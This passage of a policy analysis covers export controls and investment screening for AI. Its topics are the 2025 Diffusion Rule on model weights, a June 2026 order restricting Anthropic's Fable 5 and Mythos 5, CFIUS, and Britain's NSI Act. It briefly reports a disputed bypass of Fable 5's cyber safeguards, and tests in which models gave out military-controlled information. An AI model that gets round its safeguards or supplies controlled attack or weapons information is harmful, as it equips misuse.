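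The entry covered a model if its developer kept the weights private and used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train it. BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of ability because a company can estimate it before a model is finished. In January 2025 the threshold was about twice the computing used to train the most advanced models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the entry covered no existing model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI passed the threshold the next month with Grok 3.

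BIS exempted published weights but not closed models built on them, so a company that downloaded a huge open model and trained it slightly could have needed a licence for the result. To avoid this, the entry covered such a model only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 10^26 of its own before it needed a licence, since that would be a quarter of the new total of 4 × 10^26.

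The threshold could also rise, because the entry did not cover a closed model if its developer had used less computing than it would take to match the best published model. This sensibly avoided controlling models whose equals anyone could download, but it made the reach of an American control depend on what foreign companies released. The best open models now trail the leading closed ones by only a few months, so a similar rule today might not cover a model for much longer than that.

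Companies needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world. Those headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse licences to everyone else.

The rule was much looser for foreign employees. BIS (2025) exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters in the United States or the favoured countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American lab could therefore have worked directly with weights that the lab could not have sent to an office in Beijing. A visiting researcher or summer intern from China would probably not have qualified, because the definition normally requires at least a year's employment.

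BIS's security standards for data centres did require more checks on people. Operators had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military, and look more closely at the continuing ties of anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. These checks were based on a person's career instead of citizenship, much as Augustine's committee had recommended in 2007. The standards also required operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as model weights. This was the closest the rule came to controlling know-how, but the rule did not require a licence to share those techniques.

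The control also did not cover hosted services. A foreign customer could still query a covered model over the internet and use its answers for distillation. The security standards required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, but the limit was meant to stop someone from extracting the weights themselves.

Allies and American companies immediately objected to the Diffusion Rule, as *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) noted. India and Israel complained of being left out of the favoured group, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also outside it. Most of the changes Carnegie Endowment recommended concerned countries and chips, so the control on model weights seems to have become part of a dispute that was about other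 things.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The announcement did not repeal the rule. BIS sent the White House a draft to rescind parts of it in February 2026 but withdrew the draft two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

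For 18 months, then, the regulations contained a licence requirement for American companies that the government had promised not to enforce. BIS restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 by writing to the company. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the entry on 19 November 2026 and states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some of the provisions on chips, including its claim to worldwide authority over certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

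### Why some controls lasted longer than others

| Control | Who had the software | Dividing line | Public copies | Allied support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Thousands of companies and programmers | Key length | Many, from 1991 | Partial | Delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, then mostly lifted by 2000 |
| Intrusion tools | Specialist companies and many researchers | What the tool was designed for | Many | Over 40 countries, without China or Israel | Still in force, with wide exceptions |
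| Satellite-image software | Mapping and defence companies | Four technical features | Similar methods and data | Not adopted by early 2022 | Extended to 2023, with little visible effect |
| Closed model weights | A handful of labs | 10^26 training operations | None of the covered models | Divided | Never enforced |

A clear dividing line made a control easier to obey, but it did not make the control effective. Key length was about as clear as a line can be, and PGP still spread around the world. The line did help officials deal with companies like Netscape, which had products to sell and a reputation to protect. The line for intrusion software was unclear because it depended on a tool's purpose. As a result, the control at first threatened the people who repair flaws, and the members needed four years to correct the text.

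Public copies weakened export controls the most. Once the encryption program PGP was online, the US government could punish the person who released it but could not recall the copies. Allied support became more important as American companies lost their monopoly on a technology and foreign products improved. By 1999, buyers could choose from hundreds of foreign products with strong encryption.

Of the four, closed weights had the best chance of being controlled. Only a few companies held them, and they already had commercial reasons to keep them secret. The threshold was clear, and the entry excluded any model that its developer had published. But the control ended for political reasons before anyone had to apply for a licence, so its history doesn't show whether weights can be controlled. It might not have worked anyway, since the weights of strong Chinese models were soon free to download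 and the rule did nothing about distillation.

A control on harness code would probably fail as the control on PGP did, because good harnesses are already public. Private training environments are more like closed weights, but they have no measure like key length or training operations on which to base a threshold. BIS could count the tasks in a set, but a rival might learn more from fifty of Pellworth's hardest broken programs than from the other 4,950.

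## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The controls on encryption, hacking tools and model weights all covered files that someone could copy or send. In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted the use of two AI models that customers could query online but not download. The order lasted 18 days, and its legal basis is still in doubt.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a version of Mythos 5, which had strong hacking skills, with added safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 in advance and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

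Three days later Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it. That included Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available.

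Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly prompted the order by telling officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered the problem grave and said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

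Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them too. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said officials had given their evidence only verbally, so outsiders can't tell how serious the bypass was.

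More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to named organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

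The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

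### The two powers Lutnick cited

The first power, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

The second is a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b). It lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

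The regulation fits the order badly, because Lutnick's licence requirement applied to every foreigner, whether a nurse in Norway or an officer in Beijing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the law firm knows of no precedent for restricting all foreigners on that basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that BIS has mostly sent is-informed letters about chips and chip-making equipment going to particular customers in China.

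The government could reply that an intelligence service would not sign up under its own name and could open an account through Norway. That is a reasonable argument for checking foreign customers closely, but a poor one for locking out Anthropic's own engineers, whose names and backgrounds the company already knows.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and whether the department had applied the same standard to all of them.

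Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. Kessler said the decision reflected the government's own assessment of the risks, and named CAISI, its AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. His answer covers the rules for letters, but does not show that Commerce could skip the statute's notice process, which the four members had asked about.

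Lutnick also had to treat the models as technology, which legally means information needed for some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that Lutnick did not name any item that Fable 5 was necessary for. The regulations mention "models" in their definition of technology, but that word dates from 1996 at the latest, long before AI models like Fable 5 existed. Calling Fable 5 software would not have solved the problem inside the United States, because the deemed export rule exempts compiled programs.

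As Rozenshtein argues, the weights are the part of a model that most easily fits the definition. A control on the weights would have affected foreign employees who work with them directly, but not customers, who never receive them.

### Whether answering a query is an export

To restrict customers, Commerce had to treat a model's reply to a question as an export or, for a foreigner in the United States, as a release of technology. BIS had taken the opposite view of similar services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

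Using Fable 5 is much like using an online spreadsheet. The user types a request and gets a result without seeing the weights or the code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". BIS's 2016 position on potential access also makes it hard to argue that merely having an account counts as a release.

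Commerce's best counterargument is based on distillation. If a rival can train a model on enough of Fable 5's answers, access may eventually transfer much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue this and rejects the argument by comparing the model to compiled software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from a compiled program, yet the rules do not treat showing the compiled program to a foreigner as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

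The comparison is legally persuasive, although DeepSeek's results with its own models suggest that distillation works better than the comparison implies. But copying a model this way takes a large number of answers, and a single question from a student in Lyon transfers almost nothing. A government worried about distillation would do better to limit mass collection of answers than to ban every foreign query. Lutnick's stated concern, in any case, was how foreign intelligence services might use the models, which need not involve copying them.

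### When the answer is the controlled technology

As an alternative, Rozenshtein suggests treating the content of an answer as the export. If a model writes instructions needed to build a controlled item, those instructions may themselves be technology. The customer has plainly received them, so nobody has to stretch the meaning of "release".

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law already covers such answers, because it defines controlled information by its purpose, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers for information likely to fall under ITAR, the rules for military items. Every model supplied some in at least one category in response to straightforward questions, without any attempt to get around its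 safeguards. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the results are stronger evidence of a legal problem than of a military one.

Applied consistently, this theory would put every large AI developer at risk of liability. The company that runs the model would probably count as the exporter, and it could face a civil penalty even if a user had tricked the model, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault. The company would also struggle to sort lawful answers from unlawful ones. Much of what a model writes repeats published material, which is exempt, but a new combination of published facts may not be. An expert can need hours to classify a single piece of information, while a model has to answer in seconds. The classification can also depend on the reader's nationality, which the reader can lie about.

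Under this theory, Lutnick could have issued a much narrower order for Fable 5, requiring a licence only for attack instructions. The control list includes technology for developing intrusion software, so detailed instructions for an attack could need a licence, while the 2017 exemptions would protect many reports of flaws to the people who fix them. Lutnick instead restricted the models as a whole, which also prevented foreigners from using them for unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return.

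### Legion's lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, gave the courts a chance to settle some of this when it sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Congress exempted most decisions under that act from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so an argument that the department had merely acted unreasonably would probably have failed.

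Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. Treasury sanctions are based on those powers. Sanctions might otherwise look like a better tool than export controls for restricting a hosted model, since sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

No court appears to have ruled on the case. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored the company's access to its model and gave the judge a reason to dismiss the suit as moot. Legion could respond that Lutnick has kept the power to reimpose the controls.

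Congress had already started work on a law that would give BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network. Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

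The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging its passage on 25 June, and the Senate does not appear to have acted since. The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they cannot buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. The House version is broader and might cover a hosted model, but only if the courts accept that querying a model counts as access to an item under export law.

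### The November rule on rented chips

In November 2026 BIS limited the renting of chips without waiting for the bill, by regulating the chips as physical goods, which it already controls. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

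Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for such a customer. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

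BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies.

The rule covers computing power, not access to models. It doesn't require Anthropic to get a licence before Claude answers a question from abroad, or settle the dispute over whether such an answer is an export. A Chinese lab that can no longer rent enough chips in Malaysia may even find distillation more attractive, because it requires less computing power.

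### Why a nationality test shut out Americans too

The June order restricted access by location and by citizenship or immigration status. An online service can estimate a customer's location from their internet connection, though customers can disguise it. It has no similar way to learn their citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic could not use connection data to distinguish a green card holder from a student visa holder in the same Boston office, though only the green card holder could lawfully have used Fable 5.

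Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company could not check that many passports in one evening, and mistakes carried criminal penalties. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have excluded most people abroad but not foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic therefore turned the models off for Americans too, although export law gives the government no general power to stop Americans in the United States from using an American product.

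The deemed export rule works better in an office because employers know whom they have hired, but business customers would still have had trouble. If Pellworth's agent had run on Fable 5, the company could have kept its Chinese engineer on a work visa from using the model and let the colleague with a green card keep using it. But Pellworth's customers also use the model whenever they use the agent, so Pellworth would have had to ask them about the nationality of every employee with an account.

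Lutnick's second letter avoided this problem by naming organisations and exempting their foreign employees, so a company on the list could let all its staff use Mythos 5 without checking their nationality. The November rule is workable for a similar reason, since a data centre has relatively few customers large enough to rent 750 advanced chips and can find out who owns each of those customers.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order applied to foreigners simply because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The terms for lifting the order support this. All three of Anthropic's commitments concerned security, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. If foreign access had been the real danger, officials would have needed a way to limit it before letting the model return.

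### What the order stopped and what it cost

The order mainly restricted access to one form of agent know-how, the behaviour of a hosted service. It did not cover Claude Code or other harnesses. Foreign engineers at Anthropic kept what they had learned from building the models, but for two weeks they could not learn more by using them.

The order gained little time against distillation. Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and MiniMax had redirected its traffic to an earlier Claude release within one day. Rivals could also keep querying Anthropic's older models. Even if the order had stopped all copying of Fable 5, the delay would have been 18 days, which is short compared with the four to seven months by which Chinese models trail in cyber skills.

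The order did much more to increase the government's bargaining power than to cause delay. Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future models as well as the two in dispute. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was already sharing its plans with officials. But S&P Global reported that Kessler said at the July hearing that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer did not follow the process in the president's June executive order. The executive order, signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, described cooperation with the government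 as voluntary and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Some of the harm fell on the people the government wanted to protect. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticizes the order because security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Rozenshtein noted at the time that shutting out Anthropic's foreign staff also risked excluding researchers who could have helped repair the safeguards.

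The order's longer-lasting damage may be to America's position as a supplier. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5, for example, would have lost it overnight, with no date for its return. It could avoid that risk by running an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers, and most of the best open models are now Chinese.

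## Screening of foreign investment into AI companies

Most of the foreigners whom Lutnick barred from Fable 5 were customers, who see only a model's answers. An investor can ask for much more, including source code, test results and engineers' time. Many governments therefore screen foreign investment separately from exports. China is one of them, and it reversed Meta's purchase of Manus after a security review. The US screening body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads.

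### From filing to decision

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of a US business, whatever the business makes. Even a minority investor has control if they can decide important matters, such as whether to sell the company or dismiss its chief executive.

CFIUS has power over stakes that don't give the investor control only if the company is what the regulations call a TID US business, meaning one involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also get a board seat, the right to send an observer to board meetings, a say in important decisions about the technology or data, or access to technical information that is not public. This information includes know-how, such as the methods needed to design or test a critical technology, but not financial results. There is no minimum stake, and in an example in eCFR's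 *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, 4% with an observer seat is enough.

The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS has 30 days to assess, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, and CFIUS can add an investigation of up to 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. If it still sees a risk that no conditions would fix, it can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, cases that went to investigation took 83 days on average, excluding a total of more than 120 days when government shutdowns suspended the deadlines.

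Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it normally cannot review it again. But its power to call in a deal that nobody filed never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

CFIUS can also let a deal proceed on conditions that the parties accept, which is called mitigation. It can forbid an American company to share trade secrets or technical information with its new investor, restrict communication between the two, and limit which staff can access certain systems. It can also require the company to appoint a government-approved security officer or get permission before foreign nationals visit. These conditions suit know-how better than a licence does, because they can cover a company's meetings and passwords as well as its files. But officials have to check that the parties comply. CFIUS agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six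 agreements and conditions they were monitoring.

### The link to export control lists

An investor must file if a foreign government holds a large share in the investor and the investor is buying at least a quarter of the voting interest in a TID business. An investor must also file if the business makes a critical technology and would need US permission to export it to the investor or to someone with a large enough stake in the investor.

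eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines critical technologies by reference to other lists. The definition covers military items, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, emerging technologies that BIS controls under the Export Control Reform Act, and items on BIS's control list that America controls under international agreements or for a few other reasons. It has no separate entry for AI. Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings* explains that the filing rule also depended on a list of industries until 2020, when the Treasury replaced that list with the export licence test.

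An ordinary harness is EAR99, so it is not a critical technology. A foreign investor in an agent company that makes one therefore has no duty to file with CFIUS, and if the stake gives no control, CFIUS usually has no power to review it. The investor could sit in on the company's board meetings for years without any official having the right to object, unless the company also holds sensitive data or runs critical infrastructure.

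BIS's export control lists matter much less once a deal is before CFIUS. A 2022 executive order directed the committee to consider how a deal would affect American leadership in technologies including AI, so it can find a risk in software that BIS has never listed. CFIUS can therefore review a foreign buyer's full purchase of an agent company even if none of the company's software is listed.

BIS could also close the gap quickly. Lutnick's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied partly on the section of the Export Control Reform Act that covers emerging technologies, and CFIUS's definition of critical technologies refers to the same section. For 18 days, the two models were therefore arguably critical technologies, and a foreigner negotiating for a board seat at Anthropic might have had to file because of them. But parties to a deal use the lists in force when they first sign a binding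 agreement or reach a similar milestone, so an investor who signs a week before BIS adds a control has no new duty to file.

### An offer for 8% of Pellworth

Suppose a fund managed by a Chinese company offers to buy 8% of Pellworth and wants an observer at board meetings. The stake is too small to give control by itself, so CFIUS's power to review the deal depends on whether Pellworth is a TID business. That probably depends on the module in its code that writes working attacks.

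If the module is on BIS's list as a tool for generating intrusion software, Pellworth makes a critical technology, and the observer seat allows CFIUS to review the deal. The parties must then also file with CFIUS at least 30 days before closing. BIS's exception for cybersecurity items does not remove this requirement, because CFIUS's filing rule accepts only a few licence exceptions and that is not one of them.

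If the module is not on the list, or Pellworth deletes it before signing, the parties can probably close the deal without notifying the government. The fund would still learn which products Pellworth plans and which designs failed. It could also ask to see the 5,000 broken programs, which need no export licence either.

BIS's control list includes many programs with strong encryption, so an ordinary security feature unrelated to agents may make Pellworth a TID business. But the main encryption exception is one of the few that remove the duty to file, so the parties would not have to report the fund's stake, though CFIUS could still review it.

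Whether the fund must file also depends on its structure. If an American firm managed it and the Chinese money came from passive partners, the fund would not have to file, even for a listed technology. But a Chinese partner who received Pellworth's private technical information would have to file. The parties must also file if the buyer is based in a country that needs no licence but a citizen of a country that does need one holds 25% of the buyer's votes.

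If CFIUS reviewed the offer, it would probably ask the fund to give up the observer seat or keep its observer out of technical discussions. It could also bar the fund from Pellworth's repository. The fund might then withdraw its offer, since it would be left with an 8% share of the profits, which it could get from many other companies.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, comprising 140 declarations and 207 notices. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices. The parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven because they could not resolve CFIUS's security concerns and three for commercial reasons. CFIUS cleared 15 notices after the parties signed mitigation agreements. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the number of deals CFIUS effectively blocked rose, although it still cleared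 most deals without conditions.

Chinese investors, including those from Hong Kong, filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country. That total overstates their activity because it counts a deal again each time the parties refile it. When CFIUS counted each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest. Only eight of the Chinese filings, including declarations, involved critical technology companies, compared with 20 from Japan. Chinese investors may be avoiding companies with listed technology, or buying into companies whose technology is not listed.

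President Trump issued orders against two of the deals filed that year. His published orders from the period concern Jupiter Systems, which makes equipment for large video displays, and a chip business that had belonged to Emcore. Both buyers already owned the businesses, and Jupiter's Chinese owner had held it for about five years. An order to sell can recover the company and its patents, but not what the owner's engineers learned there before the order.

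Neither business made AI agents, and CFIUS has published no order against a foreign investor in an agent company. The lack of a published order is weak evidence about what CFIUS does in private, because the law keeps filings confidential. Software publishers and computer systems firms accounted for 40 of the 2025 notices, but the annual report has no separate category for AI.

The best-known software case is ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a video app that became part of TikTok. Musical.ly was based in Shanghai, but it had an office in California and many American users, which gave CFIUS jurisdiction over the deal. The companies did not notify CFIUS, which opened its review about two years later. CFIUS was mainly worried about Americans' personal data and Chinese influence over what they watched, and the valuable AI in the deal, TikTok's recommendation system, was Chinese.

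### Britain and the Manchester licence

Britain's screening law is much better suited to know-how. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers review purchases of assets as well as companies, and its definition of an asset includes "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Its examples include trade secrets, databases, source code and algorithms, which cover most of what Pellworth owns. A licence to use them can count as a purchase.

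The first deal that ministers blocked under the act was of this kind. The University of Manchester had agreed to license two designs, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have developed, manufactured and sold products based on them. The designs are for camera chips that process images on the sensor itself, which can help a small robot or drone find its way. The Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, stopped the licence on 20 July 2022. According to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), he did so because the technology had both civilian and military uses and the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the buyer.

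The researchers had mentioned a military use, reconnaissance, in a funding proposal, according to Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022). The university reported the deal to the government, although it didn't have to. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) explains that filing is compulsory for purchases of companies but not of assets. A less careful university could have signed the licence and immediately sent the designs to Beijing without telling the government.

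Six months later, ministers amended the order. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and let it share the technology in some circumstances with ministers' consent. The original order had probably left the university unsure what its researchers could discuss and with whom. The order did not affect papers the researchers had already published on the chips.

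Such cases remain rare. In August 2025 ministers blocked a joint venture between Versarien, a British graphene maker, and a Chinese partner. According to *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds* (Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch, 2025), the venture would have received know-how as well as physical assets. The companies dropped the plan, and ministers revoked the order in February 2026.

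Britain also decides which company purchases need a filing by sector rather than by export list. It names 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* limits that area to AI for identifying or tracking things, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. A British Pellworth would fall under cyber security, so anyone taking more than 25% of it would have to file first. A fund buying 8% would not, though ministers could call in the deal if the stake gave the fund material influence over the company.

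The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) proposes narrowing the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems, which would exclude those that only use systems licensed from someone else. Pellworth is a borderline case because it builds an agent around a model it rents. If the final wording treats the model as the AI system and the harness as a way of using it, many agent companies will no longer have to file.

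A broad filing rule also makes companies report many deals that the government then allows. British officials received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 60 deals for a closer look, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). About 99% of deals went ahead without intervention, and ministers prohibited only the graphene venture. Chinese investors made fewer than 5% of the notified acquisitions but were involved in 30% of the call-ins. If Congress wanted to cover agent companies, it could get most of the benefit with fewer filings by requiring them only when the investor has ties to China or a few other countries.

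### The European Union's revised rules

The EU's first screening regulation, in force since 2020, did not require member states to screen investments. It listed AI among the technologies that governments could consider, and let other governments and the European Commission comment on a country's cases. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a stronger version. It requires every member state to have a screening system and to screen investments in a minimum list of sectors, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. It also covers purchases by EU-based companies that a foreign investor controls. Member states have 18 months from the regulation's entry into force to comply, and each government still makes the final decision on deals in its own country.

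Because the EU lists AI separately, it avoids much of the American problem with unlisted software. But the AI heading fits the developer of a large model better than a company like Pellworth. The regulation also deals with investment in companies, so it would not normally cover a European university that licensed a design to Beijing, as Manchester tried to do.

Some members already have more precise rules of their own. Germany requires investors from outside the EU to file before they take 20% or more of a company with certain kinds of AI, including products that could be used to carry out cyber attacks automatically. The rule may well cover Pellworth's agent, whether or not its code is on an export list. Because the rule applies to what a product can do, it is harder to escape by removing one module.

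### Buying the people without the company

In July 2025 Google obtained much of what was valuable in Windsurf, a Californian maker of an AI coding tool, without buying any shares. It paid about $2.4 billion, hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its product, its brand and most of its employees.

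Google released a coding agent, Antigravity, that November, and Mohan presented it. Google already had strong models and many engineers, so the Windsurf team was not solely responsible for the product. But four months from hire to product is far quicker than most companies could manage by recruiting strangers one at a time. The arrangement transferred both code and the tacit knowledge of a team that already knew how to work together.

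Both companies are American, so CFIUS had no role. If a Chinese company had attempted the same deal, the committee would have had to decide whether a licence and a group of new employees amounted to a US business. In an example from its regulations, a foreigner who buys a warehouse acquires a business if the purchase includes the staff, customer list, equipment and software used to run it, but not if the warehouse is empty. Windsurf kept its customers and most of its staff, so a foreign buyer could argue that the business had stayed behind. CFIUS could reply that the research team and its technology were a business by themselves. It can also review arrangements designed to evade its rules, though it would need evidence of intent to evade them.

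Competition authorities have also had to consider whether hiring a company's staff can count as a merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models. Six months later, the British competition regulator decided that the arrangement counted as a merger because Microsoft had gained a team and its know-how, but cleared the deal on competition grounds. CFIUS could adopt similar reasoning, but it would probably learn of such a deal from the news, after the engineers had started work.

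In 2017, Congress considered giving CFIUS clearer power over know-how. An early version of the bill that became the current CFIUS law would have covered American companies that supplied a foreigner with both intellectual property and the support needed to use it. IBM and other large companies objected that CFIUS would have to review ordinary business abroad. Congress removed the provision and left such transfers to export controls, which don't cover most agent know-how.

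| Way to get Pellworth's know-how | Under US screening | If Pellworth were British |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the whole company | CFIUS can review it, but filing may be voluntary | Filing is compulsory |
| Buy 8% with an observer seat | CFIUS can review it only if Pellworth is a TID business | Ministers can call it in if it gives material influence |
| License the source code | Normally not covered | Ministers can call it in |
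| License the code and hire the team | Covered if together they amount to a business | Ministers can call in the licence |
| Pay a university for joint research | Normally not covered | Ministers can call it in if the sponsor gains rights to valuable results |
| Hire individual engineers | Not covered | Not covered |

Research contracts are easy to overlook because no company changes hands. A foreign firm could pay a US university to develop training environments for agents and receive the results under the contract. US universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Education Department, which does not approve them in advance. Export law would usually exempt the results if the researchers intended to publish them.

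Recruitment is even simpler, as Tencent showed when it hired Yao Shunyu. A Chinese company can also open a laboratory in San Francisco and offer Pellworth's engineers more money. CFIUS normally can't review this, because starting a new business is not a purchase. In February 2025 President Trump said he wanted to strengthen CFIUS's authority over such investments to limit foreign adversaries' access to American talent, especially in AI. The added authority would let the committee stop the laboratory from opening in California, but it would not stop the engineers from moving to Shenzhen.

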